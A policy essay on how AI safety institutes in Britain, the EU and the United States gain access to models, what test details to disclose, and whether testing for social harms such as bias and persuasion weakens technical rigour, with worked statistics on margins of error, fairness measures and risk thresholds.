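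A House of Commons select committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament. According to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, a new regulator, separate from UK AISI, would be able to demand independent checks of a company's safety claims, pause risky training and prohibit a release. Companies with high-risk systems would also have to give independent evaluators meaningful access.

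The government has not gone that far. In October Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary", but in IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute said his plans contained no new regulatory power, timetable or obligation on developers. At the end of November, according to the Prime Minister's Office, Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, which they can decline.

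The European Commission does not need companies' consent to evaluate their models. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, order corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). *Article 92*, in the European Commission's edition of the AI Act, lets the office evaluate a model when a company's documents are not enough to show whether it has complied, or to investigate a serious risk across the Union. The office can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and can request access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means.

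The AI Office first used its new powers within a month, by sending formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the first requests to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. One set of requests covered security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. If the answers are inadequate, the office can conduct its own evaluation. No such evaluation appears to be public yet.

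Legal power doesn't guarantee openness either. The Commission did not publicly identify the companies that received the safety questions. A law that gives an institute access should therefore also specify what the institute must publish, and let companies request removals but not veto a report.

A power to test also requires staff to run the tests. According to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers began, compared with more than 100 technical staff at UK AISI. Britain could staff the tests more easily than the EU, but it would have more trouble enforcing the power because, as the Commons committee acknowledges, firms based in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction, develop most of the advanced models.

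Parliament could make giving the institute access a condition of selling a model in Britain. This would work best with a company that wanted British customers and was free to cooperate. But if the White House told the company not to share a model, the company might delay its British launch, and the institute would still have nothing to test. The EU has the same problem, though fewer companies would be willing to give up a market of its size.

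Companies might also do only what the law required. They now sometimes give UK AISI versions of their models with the safety filters switched off, which makes tests of what an attacker could do more realistic. A carefully written law could require this, but it could not easily require a company's engineers to be helpful. The committee's plan for a separate regulator may reduce the problem, since UK AISI could keep its cooperative relationships while the regulator compelled companies to comply.

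Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute should also make itself less dependent on early access. They would like it to make Inspect the standard tool for private testing firms and to do more research on subjects such as verifying and tracing what AI agents do. None of this needs a company's permission. An institute with other valuable work could more easily refuse bad terms, though that work would not replace testing unreleased models.

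### What to withhold from each layer

The table applies these reasons to the layers of a test method. The entries apply to an institute that has agreed its publication terms in advance and can delay publication while a company fixes a serious weakness.

| Layer | Valid reason to withhold | Best partial disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Software framework | Very little, apart from passwords and code that belongs to a company | The code, without those parts |
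| Description of tasks | Details that would themselves help an attacker | The subject, type and number of tasks, and the languages and groups they cover |
| Test items | Contamination, gaming and danger | Invented examples, retired items that are safe to release, and an error rate from vetted reviewers |
| Elicitation settings | Prompts that still get past a model's safeguards | Attempts, computing budget, tools and filters at once; the prompts after a fix, if safe |
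| Scoring rules and graders | Marking schemes that contain dangerous or reusable answers | The definition of success, and how often AI graders agreed with human markers |
| Transcripts | Dangerous answers, unfixed weaknesses and items still in use | Safe extracts, and a vetted review of a random sample |
| Results with uncertainty | The identity of an unreleased model, or a result that points to an unfixed weakness | Scores, counts and margins of error, with the model's name from launch |
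| Rule for concluding | Gaming, until the test is over | A hash before the test, and the rule itself with the results |
| What happened afterwards | Details of weaknesses that remain unfixed | The number of weaknesses reported, fixed and still open |

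## Does testing for wider social harms weaken technical rigour?

A test of a narrow ability usually has a clear task and score. For example, a model that attacks a practice network either reaches the target or doesn't. Harms to society are harder to measure. A small harm may affect millions of people, none of whom thinks it worth reporting. The same model may be harmless in one product and damaging in another. People also disagree about what counts as a harm, so some will object to any test for "biased" political answers.

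People who favour a narrow remit fear that an institute testing for wider social harms would produce vague measures and overstretch its staff. They also fear that it could be drawn into party politics, which would make its findings on hacking easier to dismiss. People who favour a wider remit fear that the institute will give precise answers to questions it chose because they were easy to measure. Bean and colleagues found this problem in their review of benchmarks. A government that knew a model's exact success rate at hacking, but nothing about how it treated disabled job applicants, might wrongly assume that the risk to those applicants was small.

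A wider remit weakens technical testing more at a small institute than at a large one. A test's margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of attempts, so making 10% fewer attempts widens the margin by only about 5%, for example from 10 percentage points to 10.5. UK AISI could probably move a tenth of its budget, or £6.6 million a year, to social harms without losing much precision elsewhere. The American institute had only about a dozen staff in 2024, so the same decision would have taken one person away from technical testing, perhaps its only specialist in some subject.

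### Why Britain dropped bias

Under the UK government's 2023 founding paper, the institute's early tests would cover harms to society, including biased outputs, systemic discrimination, and effects on democracy and trust in institutions. Some testing would happen after a model's release, using incident reports and usage data. The government knew this would be difficult and suggested research into measuring "diffuse and hard-to-measure effects", treating poor measures as a problem for the institute to solve.

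Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the Bletchley summit, took a similar view when he appeared before MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee less than a week later. The chair asked whether unacceptable bias in an AI system was a safety risk. Clifford replied, "I think it is a safety risk", according to the committee's *Oral evidence* (2023).

Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the next government, reversed this on 14 February 2025. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, announced that the renamed institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would work on the most serious risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office.

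In a letter to the chair of a Commons committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) gave three main reasons:

- The change matched what the public expected of such a body.
- His department dealt with bias elsewhere, through its work on AI assurance and the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports projects to reduce discrimination.
- AI systems had become clearly better over the past 18 months at the things that matter most to national security.

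The third reason is the strongest. An institute with limited staff should pay more attention to a risk that is growing quickly, and no private laboratory has the secret knowledge needed to test for some of these risks. The first reason is weaker because Kyle cites no evidence in the letter of what the public expected. The second is true, but supporting other people's projects is quite different from testing an advanced model for bias before its release, and Kyle names nobody who would do that testing.

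Kyle also told Parliament that the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on", according to the UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). This claim is hard to reconcile with the founding paper or with the institute's 2024 test for biased career advice. But he did not claim that bias was impossible to measure or that testing for it had made the institute's other work worse. The decision was about priorities, so it is not evidence that social testing weakens technical testing.

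The best-known criticism came from Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute. According to UKAuthority, he accepted that dealing with national security risks was "an essential duty of any government". But he complained that ministers had explicitly removed bias from the agency's focus and left it unclear who would deal with harms they had promised to tackle. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported his warning that scandals over biased systems could turn the public against AI. Fortune (2025) asked the government who would monitor bias instead and had received no answer when it published.

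Keeping bias in the remit would not have satisfied two other critics. The AI Now Institute objected to the closer partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory because it thought that using advanced models in defence would itself create security risks. The Center for Data Innovation, which favours wider use of AI, thought the institute already concentrated too much on "narrow AI risk". In *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (ITIF, 2025), the center called for an "AI Solutions Institute" that would spread good practice in using the technology.

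The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* suggests that the new remit covers harms with "a clear perpetrator", such as a terrorist or a fraudster. This explains most of the list and why bias was dropped from it, since a biased hiring system may have no perpetrator. But Kyle's letter also mentioned risks that come from the models themselves, and loss of control stayed in the remit even though it has no human perpetrator and is hard to measure.

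### The parallel change in the United States

Four months later, the Commerce Department told the American institute to concentrate on "demonstrable risks". In practice this favours risks that testers already know how to demonstrate, though it sounds like a demand for rigour. Testers cannot demonstrate a harm until somebody has worked out how to measure it.

NIST continued some of this work. In November 2025 it published a report on ARIA, its programme for testing AI with real users. In August 2026 it also asked for comments on a draft testing guide, the TEVV-Athlon framework (NIST, 2026). According to a notice from UMBC (2026), a university in Maryland, the guide helps organisations design tests around the real-world risks of their own systems. The United States therefore mostly separated the two kinds of work rather than abandoning one, though the body that sees unreleased models has the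 narrow remit.

Politics can still affect this work. In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days at a security conference in Virginia trying to break AI systems as part of ARIA, and found 139 new ways to do it. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, the results stayed unpublished, reportedly because of political pressure. If the report is right, an institute can't protect itself from politics just by sticking to technical subjects, since finding ways to break AI systems is about as technical as its work gets.

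### Which harms go untested

If neither institute tests for social harms, developers or outside researchers might. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) looked for these tests in 186 reports that developers released with their models. They also examined 248 later sources, most by outside researchers, and interviewed ten people who worked for developers.

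The scoring covered seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance between groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial cost, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. A report scored 0 for a subject it ignored, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a result with little detail about the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the test.

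Developers' reports averaged 0.77, while outside evaluations averaged 2.64. The gap is real but probably smaller than it looks. Reuel and colleagues found outside evaluations by searching for papers on each subject. A paper about bias could hardly average 2.64 if it also received zeros for privacy and energy use, so the outside average seems to cover only the subjects a source addressed, while developers got a zero for every subject they left out. It is safer to conclude that outsiders explain their tests well and that developers often report no test.

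Coverage varied greatly by subject:

- Working conditions appeared in only 8% of the developers' reports, or 15 of the 186, and outsiders barely covered them either.
- Privacy scored zero for every one of the 22 models released in the second quarter of 2025.
- Environmental cost fell from an average of 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 in the same quarter of 2025, although the first figure covers just four models.
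- Sensitive content got the most consistent attention from developers and outsiders alike.

Reuel and colleagues also found that some companies reported less about bias than they used to. Meta described its bias tests in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its most recent release. The trend for the whole industry is less clear, because the average score for bias reporting rose from 0.32 to 1.09 in the last quarter of the study. Only 11 models came out in that quarter, so a few good reports could explain the rise.

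The interviews support the fear that people test what is easy to test. One employee thought sensitive content received more attention partly because people knew how to measure it, while the other subjects were "fairly nebulous". Another said companies worry about toxic output because it damages their reputation. But difficulty can't explain the drop in environmental reporting, since developers had managed it a few years earlier. An employee of one company said firms had stopped because the subject had become "touchy", and another said bias was something "we downplay" in the current political climate. Ten anonymous interviews can't show how common these motives are, though the employees had little to gain by inventing them.

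The study measures how much people report, and a detailed report can still describe a bad test. It leaves out UK AISI's joint tests with companies because they cover other subjects, such as biological weapons. It also deliberately omits wider effects on inequality, trust and the concentration of power, which depend on how people use a model. Even the largest survey of social testing therefore excludes the hardest items in the British founding paper, such as effects on democracy.

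These findings partly support a narrow remit for the institutes. University researchers already test released models for bias, and an institute that repeated their work would waste its unusual access to companies and secrets. But university researchers usually have to wait until a model is released, and they can't find out what a company pays its content moderators or how much electricity it uses. An institute could add most by running a few of the researchers' best tests before release and by asking companies for facts that only they have.

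### Measuring persuasion

UK AISI's own research is good evidence that social effects can be measured well. Its study in *Science* reported three experiments with nearly 77,000 people. Participants talked to a chatbot that tried to change their minds about a political issue, and the researchers compared their opinions with those of people who had not had such a conversation. They used 19 models and 707 issues, so the result did not depend on a single chatbot or on one topic where people were unusually easy to persuade.

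Special training made the models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27%. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people had worried about most, mattered less. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

This study is at least as rigorous as most tests of hacking. The researchers assigned people to groups at random, so a difference between the groups was unlikely to come from who was in them. They also had enough participants to detect small effects. If opinions on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25 points and each group has 5,000 people, the margin of error on the difference between the groups' averages is 1.96 × 25 × √(2/5,000), or about one point. UK AISI's hacking results from ten attempts have margins of error of about 25 or 30 percentage points.

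The experiments still don't show that persuasion leads to harm. Study participants may read a chatbot's arguments more patiently than voters would at home, and someone whose opinion moves five points on a scale may vote as before. Persuasion isn't always harmful either. A chatbot that talks a frightened parent into vaccinating a child uses much the same skill as one that talks the parent out of it. The researchers' accuracy check helps here, because more people would object to a chatbot that persuades with false claims than to one that merely persuades.

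The founding paper listed persuasion twice, once as a tool for malicious actors and once as a harm to society. An institute could run the same experiment under either heading. Ministers can call the work security or social science without changing the quality of the measurement.

### A field test with ordinary users

NIST's ARIA programme instead observed people using AI for everyday tasks. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot, for which five organisations supplied seven applications. Each application had to do at least one of three tasks: discuss a television series without giving away the plot, plan a meal around someone's diet, or plan a trip.

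NIST tested the applications in three ways. It sent them a short script of questions, asked red teamers to trick them into breaking their rules, and had field testers use them normally. A field tester might ask for a recipe that suited an allergy, continue the conversation for as long as necessary, and then fill in a questionnaire about whether the information was accurate and helpful, whether they trusted the application, and how likely they were to cook the meal. Trained annotators also read the conversations and judged them separately.

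*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reports results for three of the applications, with data from 19 field testers and 51 red teamers. Scores run from 0 to 10, and a higher score means a greater risk that the application would not do its job reliably.

| Application | Scripted questions | Red teamers | Field testers | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
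| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

The scripted test made the television guide look better than it did in normal use and the meal planner look much worse. If NIST had used only the script, it would have worried about the wrong product. *Reality Check* (2025) similarly argues that watching people over several sessions can reveal rare or unexpected problems that a single scripted question misses.

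But the evidence is thin. The script for the meal planner had only eight questions, and Greenberg and colleagues warn that the planner's high score comes from a small sample. They give no margins of error and advise against using the scores to rank models. With only nineteen people, if half of them had a problem, the margin of error on that figure would be about 22 percentage points either way. In its original plans for ARIA, NIST had expected field tests to produce a "large number of human interactions". A bigger sample would fix much of this but would cost more.

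The annotators also struggled to decide whether an application had broken its rules, and could not do so in 111 of their 741 initial judgements, or 15% (NIST, 2025). This supports people who fear vague measures. It also shows that evaluators can deal with vagueness by counting the undecided cases and publishing the number. Graders of dangerous biology answers presumably disagree sometimes as well.

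Asking users also has a limit, because they may not notice some harms. Field testers of the television guide gave it the best possible score, 0, for not revealing spoilers. Annotators gave the same application 3.26 for breaking its rules, either by revealing a spoiler or by withholding harmless information. Somebody who hasn't watched a series may not recognise a spoiler. Similarly, a job applicant rejected by a computer doesn't know how it treated the other applicants. An institute that relied on complaints would miss this sort of harm, so it needs controlled tests as well, such as submitting applications that are identical except for the applicant's name.

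### Why a test score may not predict harm

The ARIA pilot also shows why construct validity is hard to achieve. A construct is an abstract idea, such as intelligence or discrimination, that nobody can observe directly. Testers must define it, choose tasks that stand in for it, and turn what they observe into a score. The test can fail at any of these steps, even if the arithmetic is correct.

NIST chose television spoilers as a stand-in for private or dangerous information that a system should withhold, and meal planning as a stand-in for harms from personalisation, such as bias. The first choice seems reasonable, though a model might be less likely to reveal medical records than the ending of a drama. The second is less convincing. An application that puts peanuts in a recipe for someone with an allergy has failed to follow an instruction, which is a different fault from treating people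 worse because of their race, so a good score on the meal test would provide very little evidence about discrimination.

Construct validity matters as much in security testing as in testing for social harms. A successful attack on an undefended practice network is imperfect evidence that an attack on a real bank would succeed. Such a test has a clearer score than a test of bias, which makes it easy to assume that the score's meaning is also clear.

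A model's test score can also fail to predict what happens in a product. Suppose a model rates job applications and scores candidates from one group 0.2 standard deviations lower on average than equally good candidates from a favoured group. One employer uses the model to reject weak applications, with a cutoff that keeps 50% of the favoured group and, if the scores follow a normal curve, 42% of the other. A second employer interviews only the top 5% of the favoured group, and the same cutoff admits about 3.3% of the other. Although the model's bias is the same in both cases, candidates from the other group have 84% of the favoured group's chance at the first employer and only 65% at the second.

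An institute that tests only models could report the 0.2 and identify the uses where it would matter most, but not how many people would lose a job. That would require data from employers after release, which is why the founding paper called for usage data and incident reports. Few institutes could collect these for every product, but an institute could choose one or two important uses a year and work with the regulator responsible for them.

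### Value judgements in technical tests

ARIA's overall score is the highest of the three results, so the meal planner gets 6.30. If NIST had used the average, the meal planner would have scored 4.16. Statistics can't settle whether to use the highest result, which makes sense if one serious weakness is enough to make a product risky, or the average, which suits somebody who cares about typical performance.

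The same is true of the decision to call a model dangerous. Suppose a test gives a probability p that a model poses some danger. If the government acts and the danger turns out not to exist, the false alarm costs A. If it does nothing and the danger is real, the missed danger costs B. The expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × A, and the expected cost of doing nothing is p × B. Acting is cheaper when:

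p > A / (A + B)

If a missed danger is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the government should act when the probability of danger exceeds 1/20, or 5%. If it is only four times as bad, the threshold is 1/5, or 20%. Suppose the experts all agree that the probability is 10%. Two ministers could then agree about every fact and still disagree about what to do, because the first ratio implies acting and the second implies waiting.

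Experts can estimate p and supply some facts about A and B, such as how long a delay would last or how many people a pathogen might infect. But they have no special authority to say how many months without a useful medical tool are worth a given reduction in the risk of a pandemic. The people who bear the consequences should have some say in that. Companies bear much of the loss from a false alarm, through lost sales, while the public bears most of the harm from a missed danger. A company that sets its own threshold will therefore tend to set it too high.

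The formula assumes that acting removes the danger completely. If acting prevents only half of the expected harm, B is halved and the 5% threshold rises to 1/(1 + 9.5), or about 9.5%. This matters in Britain because UK AISI can warn people but can't stop a release. A warning may prevent less harm than a ban, but it also does much less harm when it is wrong. If a mistaken private warning to a company does one unit of harm and a correct one prevents 99, an institute should send the warning even when the danger is only 1% likely. It would need a much higher probability before it asked ministers to ban the model. An institute should therefore set a separate threshold for each action it might take.

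### Where a division of labour breaks down

The formula suggests that the public could help choose what an institute tests for and how much risk is acceptable, while specialists design the tests and estimate the probabilities. The EU has a roughly similar division, with separate bodies for experts and interested groups, although neither sets thresholds for the other.

This arrangement would suit tests for biological weapons. Nearly everyone agrees that a pandemic is bad, and people can discuss how cautious to be without seeing any dangerous test questions. An institute could set the thresholds months in advance, so public involvement wouldn't delay an urgent test. Specialists could then take the measurements in private.

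Testing for social harms works less well when people dispute what counts as harm, because the test has to build in one of the disputed definitions. COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend, is a well-known case in which both sides had a sensible definition of fairness. Rost cites an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, which found that COMPAS was nearly twice as likely to wrongly label black defendants high-risk as it was white defendants. The program's defenders replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups.

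A program may be unable to make its high-risk label equally reliable for two groups while also giving them equal false alarm rates. For example, in two groups of 100 people, 50 members of the first and 25 of the second will reoffend. The program labels 50 people in the first group as high-risk, and 30 of them reoffend. It labels 25 in the second, and 15 reoffend. The label is right 60% of the time in each group, but it is wrongly given to 20 of the 50 people in the first group who don't reoffend (40%), compared with 10 of the 75 in the second (13%). When the groups reoffend at different rates and the program makes mistakes, making the label equally reliable will usually make the false alarm rates unequal.

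An engineer can calculate both figures but can't say which one a court should care about. If the public asks only for "a test of racial bias", specialists will make that choice, possibly without noticing. They should instead show the public the competing definitions, with an example of whom each would hurt. An institute that can't get agreement could publish both figures.

People with experience of a harm can also improve how it is measured. Reuel and colleagues note that a bias test with only two genders leaves out non-binary people, and that an average can hide harm to people who belong to two disadvantaged groups at once. A specialist can correct either mistake quickly once someone points it out. Excluding the public from test design would make such mistakes more likely.

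Specialists can also limit the public's choice of questions without meaning to. If they list only harms they already know how to test, the public cannot vote for those that are hard to measure. The public should be able to add a harm that has no test yet, and the institute could respond with a small research project. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) similarly advises developers not to ignore a risk just because it is difficult to measure.

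An institute that consults the public on thresholds has to decide whom to ask. Suppose a hiring system saves most people a little time but shuts out a group that makes up 1% of the population. A panel of 60 people chosen at random would have no member of that group about 55% of the time (0.99^60). The panel might then accept a risk that none of its members would bear. For harms that fall on a small group, the institute should also ask that group directly, and explain its reasons if it sets a threshold the group opposes.

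Experts may also disagree about the probability. If five of them estimate the danger at 1%, 2%, 4%, 10% and 30%, the middle estimate is 4%, but the average is 9.4%. With a threshold of 5%, the institute should act if it uses the average but not if it uses the middle estimate. The formula calls for the average if all five deserve equal trust, though one expert who overestimates the danger could then decide the outcome. The institute should choose its method before it collects the estimates, and the experts should give their estimates before they know the threshold, so that nobody can adjust an estimate to get the decision they want.
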